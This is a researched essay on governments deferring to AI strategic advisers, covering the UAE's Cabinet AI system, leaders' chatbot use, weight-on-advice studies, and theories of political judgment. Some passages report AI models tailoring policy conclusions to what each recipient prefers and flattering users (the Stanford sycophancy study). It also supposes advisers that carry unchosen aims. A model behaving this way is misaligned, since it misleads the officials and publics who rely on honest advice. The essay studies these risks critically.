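# Wholesale deference to AI strategic advisers and the loss of political judgment

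## AI advisers to governments and the worry about them

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that recommends what a state should do on matters such as war, diplomacy, economic policy or crisis response. The United Arab Emirates approved one for its Cabinet in September 2026. By then, ministers and heads of government in several other countries had spent at least a year asking ordinary chatbots for ideas and second opinions. Military staffs also use AI, most prominently to support targeting in the Iran war.

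The worry about these systems is that leaders and their staff may move from consulting the adviser to approving whatever it recommends, and may in time lose the ability to judge strategic questions for themselves. Deference means adopting a recommendation because of who or what made it, rather than because one has judged its content. It becomes wholesale when it is the standing practice for most important decisions, whatever the recommendation says.

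### How a language model produces advice

Most AI systems that give advice in words run on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then use people's ratings and tasks with checkable answers to make its replies useful and not merely likely. When an official asks it whether to raise a tariff, the reply depends on its training, the wording of the request (the prompt), and any documents supplied with it. The model also selects words partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers each time.

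An agentic system runs such a model in a loop. The model breaks a task into steps, searches files or runs calculations, takes in the results and continues until it has a finished product. A government can create what is in effect a panel of specialist advisers by giving several copies of one model different instructions and documents.

The way an official words a question can change the advice an AI model gives. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a review for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes some small tests of this. In one, the prompt came from an imaginary policy analyst who had to answer two emails before a hearing in the German parliament. The office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, wrote that it favoured strong AI regulation and feared that big firms would entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, of the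 centre-right CDU, wrote that it feared the burden of compliance. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's draft to Esken's office called strong regulation the better supported position, while its draft to Merz's office gave the opposite answer, both with medium confidence.

In another test, the model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt credited the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many human readers would find the argument stronger coming from the foundation, since a concession from an opponent usually counts for more.

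These examples do not measure how often the reversal occurs. It did not appear every time, and the first prompt encouraged it by asking for the reply most helpful to each recipient. But real requests include the same kind of hint, since some of the official guidance and training Marsh reviewed advises civil servants to tell the chatbot who the briefing is for.

### How advice reaches a leader

A head of government seldom sees the raw material of a decision. Suppose the question is whether to impose sanctions on another country. The foreign ministry drafts options, the finance ministry estimates what they would cost, and the intelligence services assess how the other country would respond. These papers go to a central staff, which may be a private office, a cabinet secretariat, Germany's Chancellery or the US National Security Council staff. The central staff reconciles the papers, sends some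 back, and writes a short note with a few options and usually a recommendation. The leader reads the note, may discuss it with the cabinet or a smaller group, and decides. The staff then records the decision and presses the ministries to carry it out.

Every step shortens what came before, and AI can now do some of the shortening. An official in a ministry can have a chatbot summarise a long report or draft the paper, and an adviser can ask it for options nobody has raised. Redbox, which the British government built for its civil servants, is one of a group of in-house AI tools with functions such as setting out information as a Cabinet note. AI enters the process most visibly through recommendations, but summaries may matter as much, because a leader cannot weigh a consideration that an earlier draft left out.

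Marsh, drawing on work by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that when chatbot answers are passed up to senior officials and then to ministers, no one along the way may consider the trade-offs. Officials who put similar questions to similar models will also tend to get similar answers. Agreement among three ministries would normally give a leader confidence, but it is a weaker reason for confidence if all three papers took their argument from the same model.

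A leader with a chatbot on their phone can get advice that their staff has not filtered. The leader can use it to test what officials have written, but can also arrive at a view that no official has checked.

### The Emirati systems

The UAE has given AI an unusually formal role at the top of government. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official account from Dubai Media Office, quotes him as saying that the systems are for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Over that period the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology. This rewards them for using AI rather than for agreeing with it, but a minister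 who often rejects the system's output may wonder whether assessors will count that as slow adoption.

The Cabinet AI Advisor followed on 2 September. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, it consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations drawn from approved sources. The system also follows up on decisions around the clock. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that it links new topics to past Cabinet decisions and presents final recommendations on each subject. The announcement did not name a model or supplier.

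At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system that uses agentic AI and the new adviser to help issue its decisions, for the sake of continuity and speed. The official wording is consistent with little more than faster paperwork, but also with software being closely involved in making the decisions.

Emirati commentators have insisted that people remain in charge. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), experts interviewed by the state news agency said that the adviser would support ministers without replacing them. One of them, who works on AI regulation and diplomacy, called for clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), the AI specialist Sami Abdelnour said that people must still check the inputs, weigh the political and moral side, and answer for the final decision. He also said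 that the system saves time by running analyses in parallel, where a file used to pass from one team to the next, and that this leaves officials more time to discuss strategy. That is a real gain if they use the time that way, but each handover also gave somebody a chance to object.

On 17 September the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, the government of the largest emirate, held its first meeting using an agentic AI platform. Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed chaired it. According to Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي* (2026), the platform analyses the proposals before the meeting and summarises every agenda item. During the meeting it supplies live summaries and questions, helps members check information, and can offer recommendations, with links to the original documents. Afterwards it writes the minutes and a list of actions. So one system can supply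 what members read beforehand, some of the questions they ask, and the record of what they concluded.

The council approved substantial measures that day, including an expansion of a nursery programme from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029 and a new reproductive health programme. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) describes the AI tools as having shaped the discussion, but how far they shaped the outcome is unclear. Al Bayan lists the approvals in detail but does not indicate which ones the platform had recommended or whether members rejected any of its suggestions. The launch reports on the federal Cabinet's adviser cover what the system does and what the government hopes for, but came too early to show how often ministers follow its advice. The federal government has meanwhile moved on to another platform, FedAI, which it presented on 25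 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

### What leaders and ministers have disclosed

Elsewhere leaders use AI informally, and most of what the public knows about it comes from their own remarks. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, if only for a second opinion on what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools. In his remarks, Kristersson did not link this habit to any particular decision.

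President Donald Trump has disclosed less about his own use of AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked him in September 2026 whether he used it, he said he did, but would not say how: "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, points out that the exchange does not show whether Trump consults chatbots on policy or law. The article also covers President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, who published an answer from Google's Gemini during a political dispute, and Senator Tommy Tuberville, who has said he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives.

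AlgorithmWatch looked for firmer evidence in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and its April 2026 review shows how hard it is to get. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true only if thinking about his work is not part of his job as minister, which Marsh reasonably finds hard to accept. Merz, now Germany's chancellor, has said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to the wording. He did not name the tool.

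In Britain, New Scientist magazine obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. They were simple requests, such as one for a definition of digital inclusion and another for podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for wider lists as vexatious. Usage figures are easier to get. The government's Redbox tool had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. Such figures show that officials use the tools a great deal, but they don't measure how often an answer changed a decision.

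The Trump administration's tariffs of April 2025 are the most consequential suspected case of chatbots influencing policy, but also the least certain. After the announcement, observers worked out a formula that reproduced the tariff figures, then found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Marsh calls the chatbots' influence unprovable, which seems right, since an official in a hurry could also have thought of such a crude formula.

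The worry is about what the practice could lead to. Marsh does not claim that politicians have already handed their thinking over to chatbots, and none of these cases shows that they have.

### The argument in six premises

Set out as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. The adviser is good enough to rely on. Its recommendations turn out well often enough that following them looks sensible.
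2. Haste and fear of blame favour accepting its advice. A leader with an hour to decide has no time for a second analysis, and one who rejects the advice and fails will have to explain why.
3. Acceptance becomes routine. People still sign, but their review would no longer stop a bad recommendation, which is what rubber-stamping means.
4. Skill decays, both in the individuals who no longer work through hard decisions and in the government as an organisation.
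5. Overruling the adviser becomes costly, because few people can still build a case against it and much of the government's work has come to depend on it.
6. The adviser's errors then pass unchecked, and so do any aims in it that the government never chose, whether they come from its training, its supplier or an intruder.

The argument assumes that the AI adviser is good. A government would probably stop using a plainly poor one, so years of sound advice are part of how the danger arises.

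Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Ministers might routinely approve recommendations and still keep their skill, if they get enough practice on other decisions. Individual ministers might lose the skill while the civil service keeps people who can do the analysis without the adviser. Overruling the adviser might stay easy where ministers have a second source of advice. A parliament, a court or an ally might also catch an error that the cabinet approved without scrutiny.

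If one step fails, the others may still follow. Officials who feared blame enough might routinely accept a mediocre adviser's recommendations, and the errors would then come sooner. Ministers who kept their judgment might still find an established adviser hard to overrule, because they would have to defend the decision in public.

There is no well-documented case of the whole sequence happening in a cabinet. The evidence on individual premises comes mostly from military targeting, courts, medicine and survey experiments. Decisions in those settings are narrower and more frequent than a head of government's, and it is usually easier to find out afterwards who was right. How well the findings apply to heads of government therefore has to be judged separately for each premise.

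## What wholesale deference is, and when deferring is reasonable

Suppose a cattle disease is spreading, and an agriculture minister's AI adviser recommends closing one border crossing. The minister consults the adviser if she gets its view before deciding, whatever she then does with it. She relies on it if that view changes what she does. She might ask for the argument, learn that most of the infected herds came in through that crossing, and be convinced. She defers if she closes the crossing because the adviser recommended it, without judging the case for closure herself. She might do this because the adviser was right about the last two outbreaks.

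She rubber-stamps if she signs the order after a review that would also have let through a bad recommendation, such as one that named the wrong crossing. Her signature then gives the impression of a check that does not exist. She delegates if she authorises the system to close crossings on its own whenever infections pass a set number. Delegation is more open than rubber-stamping, though it may sound more extreme, because everyone knows that no person checks each closure, and parliament can ask who chose the number.

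A minister can defer without rubber-stamping if her chief vet reads the recommendation first and would have noticed the wrong crossing. If she signs an order she privately doubts because the meeting is about to end, she is rubber-stamping it without deferring. A cabinet can also agree with its adviser often without deferring wholesale. If it follows the 95% of recommendations that are good and sends back the rest, it is still judging them.

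How often people ask for advice is separate from how much it changes their judgment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who makes forecasts. When getting a personal AI's advice took an extra step, some players never asked for it. When players had recommendations from both a personal AI and their organisation's AI, they still gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight.

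### Weight on advice

Psychologists have a standard measure of how far advice moves someone:

weight on advice = (final view − first view) / (advice − first view)

Say a leader puts the chance that a rival will back down at 40%. The adviser's estimate is 80%, and the leader settles on 76%. She has moved 36 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.9. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40%, 0.5 if she had split the difference at 60%, and 1 if she had adopted the adviser's figure.

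In experiments, most people adjust their estimates toward advice less than they should. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either, so a weight of about 0.5 on the advice is often sensible. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 sets of data with 17,296 participants and found weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 when the adviser was described as low, neutral and high quality. The participants were estimating things like the distance between two cities, which is very different from governing. But the effect of the adviser's reputation probably matters for governments, because a system that a cabinet has formally adopted comes with a strong endorsement before anyone has checked its record.

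Very different habits can produce the same average weight on advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of colours in a display with a machine's help, and compromise was the most common habit. The difference matters a good deal for a leader, whose average of 0.9 could mean that she always goes nine-tenths of the way to the adviser's view, or that she adopts nine recommendations in ten and rejects the tenth.

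The formula only works for numerical answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that for yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. Both methods need a first answer, but in government there may not be one. Members of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council receive the AI platform's summary of each item before they meet. A member who reads the summary first may never form a separate view to compare with their final decision.

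### Would anyone have stopped a bad recommendation?

A high weight doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The leader who moved from 40% to 76%, a weight of 0.9, may have asked why the adviser's figure was so high, learned that the rival had pulled its fuel trucks back from the border, and had her intelligence chief confirm it. Another leader might make the same move, with the same weight, just because the screen showed 80%.

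The two leaders differ in what would have happened if the advice had been bad. Suppose the adviser had confused this year's satellite images with last year's, and the trucks were still at the border. The intelligence chief would have told the first leader about the mistake, but the second would have settled on 76% anyway. This counterfactual test for rubber-stamping applies to the whole chain of review, because it doesn't matter whether the leader, a minister or a junior analyst catches the mistake.

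Researchers can run the test when they know the right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out a common way to classify the results, by whether the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. If the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, switching to the AI's answer is over-reliance, and keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance.

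*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is worth separating the two kinds of case. In its experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, but it was wrong in only about a third of those cases. By that count, they caught roughly two in five of its mistakes and rejected more than a quarter of its correct advice. So if a cabinet published how often it rejected its adviser's recommendations, the public would learn little from that figure about how well the cabinet reviewed them.

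Governments find this test harder to apply than laboratories do. It may take years to find out whether a recommendation on sanctions was bad, and if the government followed it, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

### Should advice replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers have long debated what a person should do with her own reasons once a better judge has spoken, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known answer. He was writing about authorities that issue directives, such as courts and governments, rather than about advisers. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes his "normal justification thesis" from his book *The Morality of Freedom*. According to this thesis, an authority normally has authority over a person if he would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following its directives than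 by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Raz then argued that a directive "should replace some of" the reasons a person would otherwise weigh (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me*). Raz called this the pre-emption thesis. For example, when two traders bring a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator weighs the contract, the delivery dates and the damage before ruling. If the losing trader treats the ruling as just one more consideration and weighs the delivery dates again, he counts them twice, and the arbitration hasn't settled the dispute.

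Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. An accountant knows tax law better than her client, who would be wise to listen to her, but this doesn't entitle her to give him orders. Similarly, a minister might be foolish to ignore an AI adviser with a strong record, but that record would not give the adviser a right to decide, and the minister would still answer to parliament rather than to the system.

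In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view that a reliable AI's output should replace your own reasons for a belief, as a directive replaces your reasons for action in Raz's theory. The main argument for this view is that if the AI has a better track record than you do, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate.

Lange rejects this. An AI system may have missed something the user knows, and its good record may lead the user to assume that it has taken everything into account. It also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a question is beyond a human expert's competence. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a user who has set her own reasons aside has none to support her decision.

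He proposes a "total evidence" view in their place, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason to add to one's own. His rule is to defer by default, but to withhold deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
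4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The two views are closer in practice than their names suggest. Suppose the leader in the earlier example spoke by phone with the rival's foreign minister an hour ago, and the adviser doesn't know about the call. Lange would have her weigh the call herself or give the adviser the details and ask again. Raz's theory also allows this, because a directive replaces only the reasons it depends on, and the adviser's estimate did not depend on the call.

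The two views should differ when the adviser has considered a point but the leader thinks it gave the point too little weight. She may think, for example, that it underrates the rival's pride. Under pre-emption she should set that objection aside, while the total-evidence view allows her to keep counting it. Yet none of Lange's four exceptions clearly covers a simple disagreement over weight, so under his rule she would usually have to defer as well. His view mostly adds a duty to keep looking for exceptions, which requires people who can still recognise them.

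### President Lee asks Gemini

A public row in South Korea in October 2026 over the president's use of a chatbot is a good test of these definitions. President Lee Jae Myung had been bringing the heads of investigative agencies into Cabinet meetings, against long custom. On 20 October the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended one. The opposition objected that an agency that might have to investigate the president should keep its distance from him. The next day Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer was that excluding the agency heads would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president.

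Opposition politicians promptly asked Gemini too. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and got a warning that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that the chatbot had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026) reports that the newspaper Chosun Ilbo also asked Gemini and got the answer that the agency heads were not, in principle, among the attendees.

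Some of these answers are compatible. A president can have the legal power to invite an investigator to Cabinet and still damage trust in the investigator by doing so. Lee had asked about the power and Kim about the trust.

Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and was not asking an AI how to govern. That is hard to reconcile with the answer he chose to publish, which called the objection sophistry, as Lim (2026) points out in *Stop saying these things about AI*. The office's denial that the idea came from the chatbot is better supported. 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*, reports the office's statement that Lee had already made the argument openly at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October, and Yi notes that Lee had been calling since January for the agency heads to attend.

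If so, Lee did not defer to Gemini. His first view, the advice and his final view were all the same, so the weight on advice is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. He was borrowing authority by using the chatbot's answer to get his readers to accept a view he already held, and any deferring would have been theirs.

The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson gave Lee's openness some support when a Korean journalist asked her about the affair. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she says that people should always disclose where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She adds that this works poorly with chatbots, because the sources they list may not be the ones behind the answer. Borrowing Gemini's authority could also lead to deference later, because a leader who has encouraged the public to treat it as a referee will find it harder to explain why he is ignoring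 it.

### Echoes, and deferring on facts alone

Deference is harder to classify when the adviser repeats the leader's own view. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Suppose a leader thinks a blockade has a 70% chance of working and makes this plain in her question. The adviser says 72%, and she adopts that figure. The weight on advice is 1, the highest possible, but her view has barely changed. Her confidence may have changed, but the formula does not measure it.

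This kind of exchange fails the counterfactual test, because the adviser would have approved a bad plan. But the plan was the leader's own, so the adviser was the one approving without scrutiny. The leader defers only if she takes that approval as a second opinion and so goes ahead with a blockade she would otherwise have doubted.

There is decent evidence that chatbots do this in private life. Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, recounts a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. They gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from an online forum in which most human commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot left participants surer that they were right, less willing to apologise and more trusting of that chatbot. A leader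 who uses a chatbot alone on her phone is in much the same position as the participants, although deciding on a blockade differs from quarrelling with a friend, and a head of government has staff who may object. Agreeing with the chatbot may also make her less careful, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion looked less closely at its reasoning.

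A leader can defer on facts but not on aims. She might accept the adviser's estimate that a sanctions package would eliminate 40,000 jobs at home, then decide for herself whether the cause justifies losing them. Leaders have long treated their statisticians this way, and it falls well short of wholesale deference even if she never questions a number. But estimates often contain aims. An adviser might put the chance that a ceasefire "succeeds" at 85%, where success means a year without fighting. A leader who also wants the hostages home and relies on that estimate has deferred on an aim without noticing, unless someone asks what "succeeds" means.

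### The case for deferring

The best argument for deferring has three premises. The leader wants the option most likely to serve her aims. On some type of question, the adviser picks that option more often than she does. And when they disagree, she can't reliably tell which times she is right. If all three hold, she should adopt the adviser's answer to every question of that type.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose each decision is a choice between two options, the adviser is right 90% of the time and the leader 70%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 100 decisions, the results on average are:

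| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser wrong | 7 | 3 |

The leader and the adviser disagree 34 times, and the leader is right in 7 of those cases, about 21%. She gets 90 decisions right if she always follows the adviser, but 80 on average if she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements.

To beat 90, she must be nearly four times as likely to override the adviser when it is wrong as when it is right, because it is right in 27 of their disagreements and wrong in 7. Participants in the used-car experiment were only about 1.4 times as likely.

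Experiments on people working with AI are mostly consistent with this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

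Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That would make the third premise most likely to hold when the second does. Their data come from older AI systems and mostly from choices among fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. So even if a leader's staff add little by choosing between options, they might still add a good deal by drafting them.

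A period in which people and machines do best together may be temporary. In freestyle chess, where players may use any mix of people and computers, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a well-known tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the amateurs' skill in working with their programs in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. Their win seemed to show that people would keep adding something, but chess programs have improved enormously since then, and a human partner now has little to add in most games.

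Forecasting is closer to a leader's work, and AI has quickly caught up with people at it. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Few heads of government would beat professional forecasters on questions like these, unless they had secret information. So the second premise is probably already true for many questions about what will happen.

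### Where the case for deferring weakens

The arithmetic works only if every decision has a right answer. Forecasting questions do, because someone can later check what happened. But two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to risk a war to protect an ally, because they differ in how much risk they are willing to take. The adviser's 90% doesn't apply to that part of the decision.

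Even the forecasts are harder to score than those in a contest. A leader needs to know what will happen under each option, but she takes only one. If the adviser says that sanctions will work and a blockade will fail, and she chooses sanctions, nobody learns whether the adviser was right about the blockade.

Track records may also be a poor guide to how an adviser will handle rare crises. An adviser that has answered 1,000 questions could score 90% overall by being right on 91% of the 980 routine ones and only half of the 20 crises. Scoring the crises separately is less helpful than it sounds, because there are so few of them. If the adviser and the leader are each right 70% of the time, the adviser still has a 17% chance of getting five crises in a row right.

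Opponents also react. Liu and Sinchaisri note that anyone can often anticipate what a widely available AI system will recommend by asking it themselves. A rival government could do that before a confrontation and prepare for the likely advice. Forecasting events that nobody tries to change in response to the forecast doesn't test how well an adviser handles such a rival.

The assumption that errors are independent also matters. Suppose the leader is wrong whenever the adviser is wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty intelligence. She is then never right when they disagree, which strengthens the case for following the adviser. But she also agrees with every mistake the adviser makes, so her review catches none of them. If their errors were independent, she would have objected to 7 of the 10 mistakes, and an objection might have led someone to look again. Shared errors are therefore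 a reason to find a different kind of check, not a reason for the leader to trust herself more.

Consulting a second AI may not provide that check. During Japan's general election in February 2026, researchers asked five models from three companies which party various voters should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, which the researchers traced to the sources the models could access. A minister who had asked all five would have seen an apparent consensus.

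People seem to find such agreement persuasive. In the used-car experiment, seeing that the AI's reading of the photographs matched its reading of the specifications made participants more likely to follow it. But Mishra and colleagues had arranged the trials so that the AI was right just as often when the readings conflicted. Seeing a conflict did not change what participants did. Ministers who see several of the UAE Cabinet's 32 AI advisers agree could make the same mistake if the advisers share a model or a set of documents.

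Deferring is most reasonable on factual questions that come up often and get a clear answer soon, such as how fast a cattle disease will spread next week. Even then, it does harm later if officials lose the skill to make such forecasts themselves. Deferring is least reasonable in a crisis that has few precedents and in which the right decision depends on what the country is prepared to risk. A government that sees its adviser answer routine factual questions correctly every week will be tempted to trust it just as much in such a crisis.

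## Political judgment and what it is made of

Political judgment is the ability to decide well for a community when facts are uncertain, aims conflict and other people will react. Deciding how much a country should risk in a crisis is a clear case. Leaders might lose this ability by leaning on an AI strategic adviser. But people disagree about what it consists of, and even about how many leaders have it.

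### Aristotle, Weber and Berlin

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings "practical wisdom" and gives the Athenian statesman Pericles as an example. He distinguishes it from science because science deals with things that could not be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. He also distinguishes it from crafts such as building, which aim at a product, whereas good action is its own end.

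Practical wisdom requires knowing particular cases as well as general rules. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Particulars take years to learn, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise. Good deliberation must also arrive at the right end, by the right means and at the right time. If a person is good at reaching any goal, including a bad one, Aristotle calls them merely clever.

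In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber asks what kind of person should hold power. He names passion (devotion to a cause), a feeling of responsibility, and a sense of proportion (the ability to take in reality calmly and from a distance). A politician with an "ethic of responsibility" accounts for the foreseeable results of what he does, including those caused by other people's ordinary failings. But Weber thinks no ethical theory can settle when a good end justifies dangerous means.

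Weber did not expect leaders to know the most. In Prussian ministries, specialist officials were far better informed than their minister, who judged their proposals and gave them political direction. For Weber, an official whose objection was overruled found honour in carrying out the order as if he agreed with it, while a leader's honour lies in a personal responsibility that he "cannot and must not reject or transfer".

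Isaiah Berlin (1957), in *Political Judgement*, argues that good statesmen grasp what is unique about a situation and could not rely on a science of politics instead. He compares them to a driver in a desperate hurry who comes to a rickety bridge. Knowing some engineering would help the driver, but only if it had already become a half-instinctive skill. Berlin's main example is Bismarck, who sensed how Germans, French and Russians would react, as far as anyone knows without consciously working it out. The Emperor Joseph II of Austria was probably much better read than Bismarck, but failed to achieve his aims.

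Horcher (2026) notes that scholars have compared Berlin's account of political judgment with Aristotle's. But Berlin thinks that wicked statesmen can have political judgment, while Aristotle holds that nobody can be practically wise without being good. So a government that loses its judgment might become worse at achieving its aims or at choosing good ones.

### Six components, and whether practice improves them

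Suppose a government is running out of foreign currency, and its finance minister wants to end the subsidy on imported fuel. The three accounts suggest that a good decision has six components:

1. **Framing the question.** The government could ask how to end the subsidy, or how to find the money, which might come from somewhere else.
2. **Reading particular people.** The head of the lorry drivers' union threatens a strike. She may mean it, or she may need a concession to show her members.
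3. **Weighing aims that conflict.** Ending the subsidy protects the currency but raises bus fares for people who can barely afford them.
4. **Timing.** A cut that people tolerate after the harvest might cause riots before it.
5. **Sensing what the public will bear.** People might accept a large price rise if the rich visibly pay too, but refuse a small one just after a corruption scandal.
6. **Answering for the result.** Someone has to defend the decision in parliament, and perhaps lose office over it.

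Framing seems to improve with experience, but only within a subject. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) reviews research showing that experts divide a problem into parts and analyse it more deeply than novices do. This skill transfers badly, and even chess masters struggled when researchers placed the pieces at random. A minister with ten years in finance may frame a currency crisis well but a border dispute badly.

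Politicians probably get better at reading people with experience too. The same review cites evidence that experienced elites are more aware of the other players and act more strategically. Elections, polls and angry meetings also give politicians fairly good, repeated feedback on what the public will accept. Feedback on timing is much worse, because a leader may face only one currency crisis and never finds out what would have happened if she had waited a month.

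Practice can teach a leader which drawbacks people tend to overlook when they weigh aims against each other, but nobody can measure how well she does this weighing. After many painful choices, she may have become wiser or just more callous. Answering for the result is an obligation, though explaining a decision under hostile questioning is a skill. Weber credited committee work in the English parliament with training ministers, and thought Germany's parliament was too weak to train leaders in the same way.

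Aristotle says that practical wisdom, unlike other reasoned abilities, cannot be forgotten. If he is right, a prime minister who learned the job before getting an AI adviser is unlikely to lose her judgment, and the danger is to successors who never have to learn it. His claim is more plausible for her sense of what matters than for her knowledge of a union's leaders, which will go out of date as the leaders change.

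### How well do experts predict?

What looks like good judgment may be luck. Berlin chose Bismarck as an example knowing that Bismarck had succeeded, and Berlin himself remarks that people of good judgment seem to be lucky more often than others. To tell judgment from luck, someone has to record predictions before the outcome is known.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election.

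On many questions the experts were no more accurate than novices, and they tended to be too attached to their own views. Simple statistical rules that extended past trends did better. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves beat those who relied on one big theory. Tetlock called these groups foxes and hedgehogs, names he took from another of Berlin's essays. The result supports Berlin's distrust of grand theories but counts against his faith in a trained political eye.

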